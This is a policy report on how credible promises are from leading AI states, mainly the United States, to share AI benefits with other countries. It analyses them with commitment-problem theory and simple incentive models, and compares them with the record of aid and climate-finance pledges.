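# The credibility of promises to share AI benefits with other countries

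## What is promised, by whom and to whom

International AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give other countries access to the economic or social gains from artificial intelligence, beyond what ordinary trade brings them. The idea exists because companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI systems, and those two countries hold far more computing power than any other. If the systems come to earn enormous profits, or to do much of the work that people now do for wages, the gains will arise abroad for most governments, under other countries' tax laws. Several governments and companies leading AI development have said they will share the gains. Other countries have to decide how much these statements are worth, and sometimes what to give up in exchange for them.

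In this report, the "leading state" is the country whose government or companies hold the most capable AI, which in most writing on the subject means the United States. A "third country" is any other country that is promised a share of the benefits.

### Computing power, access or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts ways of sharing AI benefits by stage of production. A promiser can share the inputs to AI, the finished systems, or the profits.

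The inputs are computing power (usually "compute", the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train a model. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, for example, planned an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital package for Kenya. More ambitiously, several states could pool compute, as European states pool money for the physics laboratory CERN, and allocate time on it by agreed criteria. Inputs are of little use on their own. A country with chips but no engineers gains almost nothing from the chips. About a third of the world's people also still lack reliable internet access.

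Sharing finished systems means letting people elsewhere use them through an app, a programming interface that connects a customer's software to a model on the provider's servers, or open weights, which are the model's own files that anyone can download and run. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government lender, approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help foreign buyers pay for American AI, a tiny sum for a programme of this kind. People in poor countries need help paying for AI because prices are high relative to their incomes. In January 2025, a year of the standard paid ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country.

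Money is the most flexible of the three, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on roads. A leading state could tax AI profits and raise its foreign aid. A public body could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends abroad, which Dennis and colleagues describe as a multilateral "AI Growth Bond". Or a company could pledge its profits above a very high threshold, as in the Windfall Clause proposal. In early 2025 the GovAI team judged that no existing initiative in any of the three forms was large or inclusive enough to count as a global scheme.

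The forms of sharing also differ in whether the promiser can take the benefit back, which matters a good deal for how credible the promise is. A provider can end cloud access in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a published model file or a payment that has cleared. The promiser can still withhold next year's payment.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair distribution "under conditions of safety" and counts the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities as one of its pillars, alongside redistribution and technology transfer. Under this definition, a leading state could withhold a dangerous model and still keep its promise, whereas GovAI's definition treats the same refusal as a limit on sharing. A third country would want to know which definition an agreement uses before signing it.

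### Sharing or selling?

It can be hard to tell whether a promise goes "beyond ordinary trade". One example is the agreement described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), a press release of 23 November ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the department's current name for AI). The department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. These exports are sales worth tens of billions of dollars. The US government contributes permission to export, which has value only because the same government restricts the chips.

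The larger American programme has the same ambiguity. In November 2026 the Commerce Department picked 33 groups of companies to sell complete packages of AI technology abroad, as Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). American commercial diplomats will offer foreign governments a "menu" of these packages, with faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil had warned in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the programme should not become a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

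Their complaint can be turned into a test by comparing the offer with what the country could have bought without it. Sometimes the difference will be close to zero. Dennis and colleagues concede that benefit sharing may prove redundant, and they note that people in more than 150 countries had already downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2. But they also point out that the leading state could influence the comparison by putting new controls on a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offering to relax them as a concession.

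A recent rule suggests how that might feel to the other side. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect four days before the Qatar announcement. The bureau, which licenses American exports, now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American-headquartered company that meets reporting requirements. Its stated reason is the risk that chips will be diverted to China and other restricted countries, and there is no sign that it intended the rule as leverage. Even so, an official in Jakarta could reasonably notice that Washington can now grant as a favour what local companies could buy without this licence a month earlier.

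### Why a leading state would share at all

Dennis and colleagues identify three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. The first is development. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI might raise productivity or improve health care and schooling in poor countries, though by default the gains may reach rich countries sooner. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to build, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical advantage for the leading state. It might share to win support for common safety standards, to ease a race by reducing what countries lose by coming second, to spread defensive tools against cyberattacks and pandemics, or to gain allies and customers.

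The third motive has the most money and authority behind it. President Trump founded the export programme with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), whose stated purposes are to strengthen relationships with allies and secure America's "continued technological dominance". China's government uses warmer language in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which made "shared benefits" one of three fundamental principles, with support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries and access to AI products. The GovAI team reads this, along with a $100 million American pledge from 2024, as evidence that both powers see the diplomatic value of sharing. A promise that serves the promiser's interests is in one respect easier to believe than a purely generous one, at least while those interests last.

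The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to its invention. They base this claim on several grounds, including human rights, the luck of where a person is born, and the shared human knowledge that every invention draws on. If they are right, sharing is an obligation, and a third country should not have to make concessions in return. Because the argument concerns what leading states ought to do, it gives a minister little help in predicting what they will do. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave the question of how to bring about universal benefit to later empirical work.

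### When sharing benefits becomes sharing power

Some kinds of sharing leave the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged. Disaster insurance, a cure for a disease or monitored use of a chatbot would make a country better off without making it a rival. Power sharing, by contrast, noticeably strengthens the recipient relative to the giver. Examples include handing over the weights of a frontier model or offensive military technology, or granting a veto over how the leading state develops its next system.

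The line between the two is blurry because benefits can be converted into power. Money is the standard example of a harmless benefit, but a large enough irrevocable transfer would buy chips, engineers and weapons. Access to AI can also fall on either side of the line, depending on its terms. A government or company can offer an older model or a narrow one that only does medical work. It can also monitor use, slow the model down, or keep the ability to cut off access. Each of these restrictions moves the offer back towards mere benefit, but also makes it less useful to the recipient. Keeping the ability to cut off access also makes the offer easier to withdraw.

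A leading state would go further mainly because it might want something in return, such as another country giving up its own advanced AI programme. That country would lose a source of power, and it may not accept cheap software as fair compensation. But Dennis and colleagues cite models of technological competition in which sharing AI technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, improves the follower's odds, and so draws into the race a state that would otherwise have stayed out. The sharing that would best compensate a recipient may therefore also be the kind that a leading state has most reason to refuse.

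### Who makes the promise

Governments can promise what they control, such as aid, export licences or a place in decisions, while companies can promise their products and profits. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind describes its mission as ensuring that AI benefits everyone.

A company's government can overrule its promises, and in practice this is probably true of every leading AI developer. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, reported that the US government had used export controls to shut off access to the latest models from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, and had restored it 18 days later. The company could not have kept a promise of access during those 18 days. A third country that accepts such a promise therefore also depends on the company's government, which has not promised anything.

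Recipients vary as much as promisers do. Qatar brings capital. Its agreement with the United States follows a 2025 economic partnership that the Commerce Department values at $1.2 trillion or more, including investment in the United States. Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, argues that Washington will need partners among Africa's emerging markets to carry out its AI agenda, starting with Kenya. The think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to concentrate scarce resources on "swing markets", where private companies may invest too little relative to a country's strategic interest and economic potential. That advice is sensible for a government seeking influence, but a development agency would start from need and could rank a very poor country near the top even if it had no particular strategic interest.

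### What the third country gives in return

Some requests concern AI itself. A leading state may ask a country not to build rival systems, or to shrink its own programme and rely on a share of the leader's gains. Contracts can impose similar restrictions on a smaller scale. Dennis and colleagues mention bans on developing competing models and requirements to use only the provider's cloud services.

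Safety and security rules are a more common request. The GovAI team compares a possible bargain to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. The export packages already carry such terms. The administration's plan, as quoted in *Promoting the Stack* by the think tank IAPS, says deals must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Qatar accepted requirements on physical and remote access to the chips and on customer identity checks, and American officials will monitor compliance. Third countries may also have to help police the technology. Under the November chip rule, a country that tolerates evasion risks import restrictions or a worse standing in the American export control system.

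Other requests are for things that AI needs or that its sellers want. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the US government had received 78 applications from industry for the export programme and had signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals, the lithium and rare earths that batteries and electronics depend on. A month later the State Department launched a scheme to speed trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). A country might also offer land and electricity for data centres, or open its market to American suppliers and adopt American technical standards.

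Many of these concessions come before most of the benefits and are hard to reverse. A research team that disbands does not easily re-form, and a mine or data centre stays where it is for decades.

### Dependency, and what it would take to believe

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object to the term "benefit-sharing". They write that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that talk of "benefits" hides the extraction that produced the profits. They expect the present course to concentrate power further in the United States and China and to put poorer countries under pressure to choose a side and a supplier. They suggest instead that countries with bargaining power, such as India with its huge market, press for deals that build domestic capacity.

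The objection applies even if a leading state keeps its word. A hospital system that runs on a foreign model depends on the provider however well the provider behaves, and the threat of withdrawal can extract concessions even if no one carries it out. Dennis and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a country that had planned around promised benefits could be more vulnerable after a withdrawal than if it had never received the offer. But refusing the offer does not make a country independent, because a country without its own AI industry will probably buy from the same few suppliers anyway, and on worse terms. The objection does show that a recipient has to consider where a broken promise would leave it, as well as how likely the promise is to be broken.

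A promise is credible if the recipient has reason to believe the promiser will keep it. Good intentions at the signing are a weak reason, because the people who hold them may lose office or change their minds. A stronger reason is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking the promise or makes it impossible. For instance, the promiser might deposit money with an independent party and forfeit it on default. AI adds an unusual difficulty because it could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the holder can get its way against all others and keep that position. A state with such a lead might break its promise without suffering consequences it would notice.

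Suppose a cautious finance or foreign minister is considering the offer. The country would agree to a mineral contract and end its national AI programme this year, in return for a share of gains that may arrive in ten years. What would the offer have to contain for the minister to accept it responsibly?

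## Why a promise may stop being worth keeping once the lead has grown

By the time the leading state is due to share the benefits it promised, it will already have what it wanted from the deal. It will decide whether to keep its promise according to its interests at that point, which AI may have changed a great deal. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which an agreement that would help both sides fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. They developed the theory decades ago, mostly by studying contracts, economic policy and war.

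### The usefulness of being punishable

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, since anyone dealing with it would have no remedy if it cheated. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would like to promise not to inform on him. Both men know that the prisoner would have reason to inform once free, so the kidnapper cannot believe the promise, and both are worse off. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something that exposes him to blackmail, or do such a thing on the spot, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he informed.

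A leading state that promises to share its gains is in the prisoner's position. It might sincerely want others to be able to punish it for breaking its word, because they would supply minerals or help with safety rules if they believed the promise, but its own strength makes this hard to arrange. Schelling knew the problem from practice. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he had spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, beginning with the Marshall Plan, and had continually seen his ideas borne out.

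He argued that a bargain the law will not enforce often survives only because each side expects later bargains to be worth more than the gain from cheating now. This means the leading state must still want something from the minister's country when the promised benefits are due.

### Why good intentions are not enough

A promise can stop being worth keeping even if it was made in good faith. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that this can happen even when a government's goal is fixed and shared by everybody, and the government knows exactly what its actions will do. One of its examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government would prefer to announce that it will never pay for dams there, so that people stay away. But people can see that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build the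 houses, and the army engineers then build the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce in advance differs from the best choice when the time comes.

Their other short example, patents, is closer to benefit sharing. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage inventions. Once an invention exists, that encouragement is no longer needed, and society would do better to let everyone copy it. A promise to pay a country for closing its AI programme has the same structure. The promise gives the country a reason to close the programme, but after the closure the payment can no longer influence that decision. Even a kind government might then see better uses for the money, such as giving it to a poorer country that never had an AI programme to close.

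Governments honour patents under standing rules, and because they want people to keep inventing. A government that strikes a one-off bargain with a single country over that country's AI programme has no future inventors to encourage by keeping its word.

### What changes when one side is growing stronger

The discussion so far has assumed that the promiser's power stays the same. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why a state whose power is about to grow cannot buy off a worried neighbour by promising to behave moderately later. In his model, both states understand each other's motives perfectly and want to avoid the costs of war, but the rising state still cannot commit itself to forgo the better terms that its future strength will allow it to demand. Even if the rising state conceded everything in dispute today, the neighbour might do better by attacking now if the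 power it expects to lose is large relative to its costs of war.

Fearon's historical example is Russia before 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared its growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but no one could have enforced such a deal. Whatever its general attitude to conquest, a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder because Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

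*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that a state will not accept less in the future than it could then secure by acting alone, so the most it can credibly promise to hand over later is the total to be divided minus that amount. Suppose there is 100 to divide every year. Today the rising state could secure 60 by acting alone and its neighbour could secure 30, so cooperation saves 10 that a conflict would waste. Next year the rising state will be able to secure 95. From then on it can credibly promise at most 5 a year, and a patient neighbour that can lock in 30 a year by fighting now will fight. More generally, Powell argues that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from cooperating. In this example, the shift is 35 and the surplus is 10.

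The forum post *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies Fearon's argument to a state close to building superintelligence and finds a significant risk that others would attack it first. Most third countries could not attack a leading state. They could instead decline the offer and keep their minerals and engineers, so a commitment problem would usually prevent an agreement without causing a war.

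Powell's limit still applies to them. If AI lets the leading state secure almost everything without help, it can credibly promise almost nothing for later, however large the total has become. A country can also weaken its own position by accepting. Fearon mentions Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns doubted that he would stop there, since the islands would have helped him press for more. A national AI programme may be a similar asset. It is part of why a leading state would offer payment, and a country that gives it up has less to bargain with if the payment is late.

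Fearon adds that a rising state can gain by transferring some of its new strength to others, if this removes their reason to attack. The equivalent in benefit sharing is power sharing, such as providing chips and open model weights, which would leave the recipient with bargaining power of its own. But a leading state has much less reason to make such a transfer to a country that was never going to attack it.

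### A model with two conditions

A small model makes it easier to see which parts of an offer matter. The leading state owes the recipient a single payment, D. If it does not pay, it suffers a penalty P with probability q, so the expected penalty is qP. It also loses future dealings, with the recipient and with anyone else put off by the default, which are worth F to it. A leader that considers only its own interests pays if

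D ≤ qP + F.

This is the incentive constraint: keeping the promise must cost the leader no more than breaking it. The recipient gives up something worth c today and believes with probability p that the leader will pay. Leaving aside interest and attitudes to risk, it should accept only if

pD ≥ c.

Suppose the leader gains 100 from AI, in any unit, and has promised to share 5% of it, so D = 5. The penalty for default is P = 4 and the chance of suffering it is q = 0.5, so the expected penalty is qP = 2. Default would also end future dealings worth 4 to the leader. The leader would therefore lose 6 by breaking the promise and give up 5 by keeping it, so it pays. If the recipient's concession is worth 2, the recipient needs to believe that the chance of payment is at least 0.4 for the deal to be worthwhile.

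Now suppose the gains grow to 1,000. The expected penalty is still 2, but future dealings are worth only 1, perhaps because the leader's AI systems have found a substitute for the recipient's minerals. If the leader breaks the promise, the expected penalty and the lost dealings now total 3.

| Promise | Leader's gains | Payment due | Cost of breaking | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% share, small lead | 100 | 5 | 6 | none |
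| 5% share, large lead | 1,000 | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| Fixed payment, large lead | 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The shortfall is how much the leader would gain by defaulting. It is 47 for the share, because the payment has grown tenfold while the cost of default has halved, and only 2 for the fixed payment.

These numbers are invented, and the assumption that F falls could easily be wrong. A larger AI industry will want more electricity, more land for data centres and possibly more lithium, so a country that supplies something AI makes scarcer could become more useful to the leader each year. A country whose main asset was cheap clerical labour, or a research team that it has since disbanded, should expect to become less useful. The minister therefore needs to forecast what the leading state will still want from the country in ten years, as well as judging how friendly that state's present government is.

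Schelling noted that some promises are nearly impossible to check, such as a government's promise to stimulate exports "as much as possible", and that parties may have to base the bargain on something they can observe. A promise to share the benefits of AI broadly has the same problem. If nobody can tell when the leader has broken it, the probability q is close to zero, and even a severe written penalty adds almost nothing to qP.

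### A share or a fixed sum

A share of the gains benefits the recipient only in futures where the leader would actually pay it. That weakens the case for preferring a share to other offers, which is that the recipient would prosper along with the leader. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leader's gains stay at 100 and a 70% chance that they reach 1,000. A 5% share would have an expected value of 36.5 if the leader always paid, but the leader defaults in the second case. The recipient can count only on a 30% chance of receiving 5, which has an expected value of 1.5. It gives up 2 by making its concession, so it should refuse.

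A far smaller promise, a fixed sum of 3 in both futures, would serve it better. The leader would pay, because defaulting never costs it less than 3. The recipient could then expect the full 3 and should accept. The 5% share, by contrast, is credible only if AI turns out to be a modest success, in which case there is less to share.

The fixed sum comes to 3% of the leader's gains in one future and 0.3% in the other, so the recipient gets no part of the growth, which is what much of the interest in benefit sharing is about. For the leader to pay a real share, what it loses by defaulting has to rise with its gains. A penalty fixed in today's money would not rise this way, but a deposit held in escrow by an independent party could if its value tracked AI profits.

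The two sides can also divide the exchange into steps. Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to cheat, so neither wants to go first. If they split the million into many small contributions, neither risks much at any step, and cheating forfeits the rest of the arrangement. A country could likewise ship its minerals year by year in return for yearly payments. A leader that cheated would then save one year's payment but lose the rest of the contract. This works as long as the minerals stay valuable, but it does little for a concession that cannot be divided or reversed, such as disbanding a research team. Instalments also help little if the leader's position improves sharply between payments.

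### Power shift and type shift

The most detailed work on AI and credible commitment is *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". Such assurances are meant to make a frightened adversary less likely to attack first. The paper does not examine whether the United States would keep a promise to share money or technology, but it identifies two problems that affect any promise that falls due after the lead has grown.

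They call one of them the power shift problem. A commitment has to bind a state after AI has made it much stronger. A government's behavior while other countries constrain it may be a poor guide to how it would behave without those constraints. Penalties that look heavy now may also be trivial after an enormous economic expansion. The second and third rows of the table show a simple case of this.

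In standard models of signalling, a state has a fixed "type", meaning hidden preferences that others try to infer from its conduct. The type shift problem arises because real governments lose elections, officials change their minds, and the prospect of great power may itself make them more aggressive. Patell and Guest calculate that an adversary will hold back from attacking only if the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive is no greater than the adversary's loss from a war divided by its loss from being trampled. If the adversary would lose 10 from a war and 100 from being trampled, it can accept at most a 10% chance.

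A third country can tolerate a greater risk that the leader turns against the promise, because less is at stake. In the example with D = 5 and c = 2, the recipient needs a 40% chance of payment, so it can accept up to a 60% risk. Over a long delay, the risk exceeds even this limit. Suppose payment depends entirely on the leader's willingness, and each year there is a one in ten chance that a new government or a change of mind ends that willingness for good. The chance that the leader is still willing is 43% after eight years but only 35% after ten, at which point the minister should have refused. The same offer would be acceptable if it paid two years earlier, even if the leader were no more reliable.

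Sharing promises differ in some ways from the problem Patell and Guest describe. An assurance not to attack requires the leader only to hold back, whereas a sharing promise requires it to hand something over. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that a state has to carry out a threat when the threat fails to change the other side's behaviour, but has to carry out a promise when the promise succeeds. With a promise to share gains over many years, the leader would therefore, in effect, decide again with every annual budget whether to keep it. A breach can also be harder to detect than an attack, because the leader can delay a payment or count ordinary exports towards the promised total.

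On the other hand, the temptation to break the promise is smaller. Patell and Guest doubt that any politically feasible penalty could outweigh what an aggressive state would gain from dominating its rivals, but the leader in the table would gain only 2 by withholding the fixed payment, and a penalty of that size is quite possible to design.

### Why spending money in advance proves little

A sincere leader might try to distinguish itself from an insincere one by making an expensive gesture at the start. Patell and Guest call the costs of such a gesture sunk costs, because a state bears them immediately and cannot recover them whatever it does later. They conclude that sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one when there is the prospect of a decisive advantage.

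Suppose, for example, that America would lose 10 in a war, and that an aggressive American government would gain 50 from dominating its rivals later. A restrained government would spend up to 10 on a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 60, because the gesture would save it the 10 and preserve its chance at the 50. The aggressive government can therefore match any gesture the restrained one would make, so the adversary can't tell from the gesture which kind of government it faces.

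The result carries over to benefit sharing if the honest leader keeps its word reluctantly. Suppose the recipient's concession is worth 8 to the leader, the promised payment is 5, and default would cost the leader 3. An honest leader gains 3 from the deal, so it would spend at most 3 to win the recipient's trust. A leader that plans to default gains 5, so it can outspend the honest one.

Benefit sharing differs from Patell and Guest's case because the leader may be generous. If it cares about the recipient enough to count the payment as worth 3 to itself, it comes out 6 ahead and could outspend the cheat. But it would have to waste more than 5 on the gesture, when it could simply have paid the 5 it promised. The gesture would also show only that the government making it is generous, and a different government may be in office when the payment is due.

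So the minister should distinguish spending that only impresses from spending that reaches the country. A grand summit doesn't change whether the leader will later choose to keep its promise. The country doesn't have to trust the leader for a payment that has cleared or a hospital that is already open. A leader that wants to show its sincerity with money would do best to pay part of the promised money early.

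### Would the leader share anyway?

Companies already sell AI abroad because it is profitable, and they need no treaty to make them continue. In the model, a profitable sale is a payment with a negative cost, so the incentive constraint holds without any penalty. This is a good reason to expect that third countries will be able to buy a great deal of AI. But the constraint becomes hard to satisfy when a promise goes beyond ordinary trade, to discounts or free access for people who cannot pay. The profit motive also doesn't prevent the seller's government from stopping a sale, and it doesn't guarantee a low price. Writing about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Fearon observes that less competition among oil sellers would have raised prices whatever Saddam Hussein intended. A country that closed its own AI programme would likewise have fewer suppliers to choose from, and should expect to pay more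 even if all of them behaved honourably.

Another reply is that the lead may never become overwhelming. Patell and Guest stress that nobody knows whether a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible or whether the United States is on course to get one. Even if it got one, the advantage might be temporary, and adversaries would then need reassurance only until they caught up. This is reassuring for third countries, because a leader that expects competition will want friends and customers later, which keeps F high. If American and Chinese systems remain close substitutes, a disappointed country can turn to the other supplier, so both Washington and Beijing have something to lose by defaulting.

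The leader may also come to fear the technology itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing to superintelligence and agreeing to a moratorium. In the model, a moratorium is possible when the harm from an uncontrolled system exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy. A leader that believed this was the case would need other countries' cooperation for a long time. According to the paper, the room for such an agreement is currently limited but may be growing.

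Uncertainty about the lead protects a promise of a fixed sum better than a promise of a share of the gains. As the 30% example showed, the leader pays the share only if the gains stay small, so the recipient gets little even then. A fixed sum is worth the same to the recipient whenever the leader pays it.

The speed of change also matters. Powell reports an earlier model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. If each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the states never fight. They may fight if a concession shifts it sharply, as giving up a mountain pass or a river might, although Powell finds that the shift has to be fairly large once fighting destroys part of what is at stake. Gradual progress in AI would similarly give a leader and its partners time to renegotiate. However, in the peaceful version of the model,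 the stronger state takes a little more in each round and leaves the other just indifferent between accepting and fighting. A third country could see its share of AI gains renegotiated downwards in the same way, while the relationship survives without any dramatic breach.

The most hopeful reply is that generosity gets easier as a country gets richer. Giving away 5 out of 1,000 hurts less than giving away 5 out of 100, and only about a tenth as much if losing a given percentage of one's wealth hurts about equally at any level of wealth. The fixed payment in the table falls short by 2, which is 0.2% of the leader's gains. A government would need only slight goodwill, or a slight dislike of breaking its word, to make up the difference. If AI made a country ten or a hundred times richer, only an unusually ungenerous government would refuse to pay.

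This argument seems strong for modest fixed sums but is much weaker for a share, because 5% of the gains is 5% however rich the leader becomes, and the shortfall of 47 is still 4.7% of everything it has gained. Financial penalties also become easier to bear as wealth grows. Abundance therefore weakens the threat of punishment while making goodwill more effective, so the promise depends more on goodwill and Patell and Guest's type shift problem matters more.

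A larger economy does not reduce how much relative position the leader loses by sharing power. A leader in a close race may not regard even its money as spare, because it could spend all of it on more computing power.

A generous leader also chooses how much to give. If it is willing to give only 1, and the recipient gave up something worth 2, the recipient has lost by the exchange even though the leader thinks itself kind. Slight goodwill can support a minimum share for the poorest countries, which would be worth a great deal to them, but it is poor security for a country that has to make a large sacrifice first.

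Researchers can partly test whether governments behave this way without waiting for advanced AI. For decades, rich countries have been able to do a lot of good abroad at a small cost to themselves, and they have made many pledges to do so.

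## What aid, climate-finance and vaccine pledges show

Rich countries have often promised money or medicine to poorer ones, and three of those promises are large enough to compare with what was delivered. Donor governments accepted a target for foreign aid in 1970 and another for climate finance in 2009, and in 2020 they backed a scheme to share Covid-19 vaccines. In each case the donors were already far richer than the recipients and had little to fear from them, so the record is a fair test of goodwill. A promise to share AI benefits would depend increasingly on goodwill as the leading state became too powerful for penalties to deter.

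### The aid target

The 0.7% aid target comes from the UN General Assembly's *International Development Strategy for the Second United Nations Development Decade* (1970). It says each economically advanced country "will exert its best efforts" to give at least 0.7% of its annual national product as official aid, meaning grants and cheap loans from governments, by the mid-1970s. A government that fell short could therefore say it had promised only to try. The British government's notes to the *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* nevertheless describe the resolution as having committed all these countries to reaching 0.7% by 1975.

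The United States did not promise even that. According to *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compiles aid statistics for its mostly rich members, the United States supported the resolution's general aims but stated that it did not subscribe to specific targets or timetables. The country most likely to be making promises about AI therefore broke no promise by giving little aid.

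Devex's *The 0.7 percent club* lists the years in which countries first reached the target: Sweden in 1974, the Netherlands in 1975, Norway in 1976, Denmark in 1978 and Luxembourg in 2000. Only Sweden and the Netherlands met the deadline. In 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), four of 34 donor governments gave more than 0.7% of national income: Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark. The 34 together gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their national income. At 0.7% they would have given roughly $470 billion.

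Aid in 2025 was 23.1% lower in real terms than the year before, the largest annual fall on record. In 2024 it had been 0.34% of national income, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, forecasts a further drop to $152 billion in 2026, or 0.23% of national income, and to 0.21% by 2028.

Donor countries give far more aid in dollars than they did in 1970, but not a larger share of their income. The share was about a third of one percent in 1970 and almost exactly the same in 2024, although income per person in those countries more than doubled in between. This fits the idea that modest goodwill can support a modest payment, and gives no reason to expect the share to rise if AI makes the leading AI country rich. Donors made their latest cuts even though their economies grew by 1.7% in 2025. The OECD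 calculates that aid would rise by 1.4% in 2026 if donors gave the same share of their income as in 2025.

Before 2024, aid was low but looked dependable. It grew by 38% across the two oil shocks of the 1970s and by 20% during the debt crises of the 1980s, and it kept rising through the financial crisis of 2008. Then the five largest donors (the United States, Germany, Britain, Japan and France) all cut aid in the same year for the first time. Relying on several donors gives less protection than it seems to if the same pressures, such as rising defence budgets, affect all of them at once.

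This promise slipped because governments set aid budgets yearly. A government can accept a target for the next decade, but it can't commit the money that far ahead, and each new parliament weighs aid against claims from its own voters. Britain reached 0.7% in 2013 and tried to protect the target by writing it into law in 2015. The law makes a miss easy to detect, but its only sanction is that a minister must explain the miss to Parliament. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence.

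### The closure of USAID

The United States accounted for three-quarters of the 2025 fall in aid. Its aid dropped by 56.9%, the largest annual reduction by any donor on record, to about 0.1% of national income. Most of its development aid had gone through the US Agency for International Development (USAID), founded in 1961. President Trump paused foreign aid on his first day back in office in January 2025. By March the Secretary of State had announced the cancellation of 83% of the agency's programmes, and on 1 July the State Department absorbed what was left.

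Congress had already approved much of the money. It later agreed to cancel nearly $8 billion in foreign aid, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the administration to withhold a further $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. So until the money arrived, recipients could still lose aid that Congress had approved.

The OECD reports that American core contributions to the UN system fell by 87.2% in 2025. Humanitarian aid from all donors fell by 35.8%, and direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3%. The countries that relied most on outside money for clinics and medicines are among those facing the largest cuts. External sources fund about 60% of health spending in both Malawi and South Sudan, and the OECD projects that direct health aid to them will fall by 50.8% and 42.4%, respectively, between 2024 and 2026. Dennis and colleagues warned about this danger of planning around a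 promised benefit.

Deaths from the American aid cuts are harder to count. Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in mid-2025 that the cuts, if they continued, could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. They compared death rates across 133 countries over two decades with the amount of USAID money each received, then projected the relationship forward. Their estimate assumes that nobody replaces the lost money, but other donors or the countries themselves may replace part of it. Some of the past association between aid and survival may also have other causes. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the toll would still be in the millions.

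### A hundred billion dollars a year for climate

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, developed countries committed to a goal of "mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. The *Copenhagen Accord* allowed the money to come from public and private sources. Because the goal was joint, no country owed a particular sum, and the word "mobilizing" let governments count private investment that their own spending had attracted.

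By the official count, developed countries met their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance two years late. They reported $83.3 billion in 2020, a sixth short of the goal in the year it was due, and $89.6 billion in 2021, then passed it with $115.9 billion in 2022. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal for third consecutive year* (2026) puts the total at $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. Governments had extended the goal to 2025, and the OECD does not expect figures for that year before 2027.

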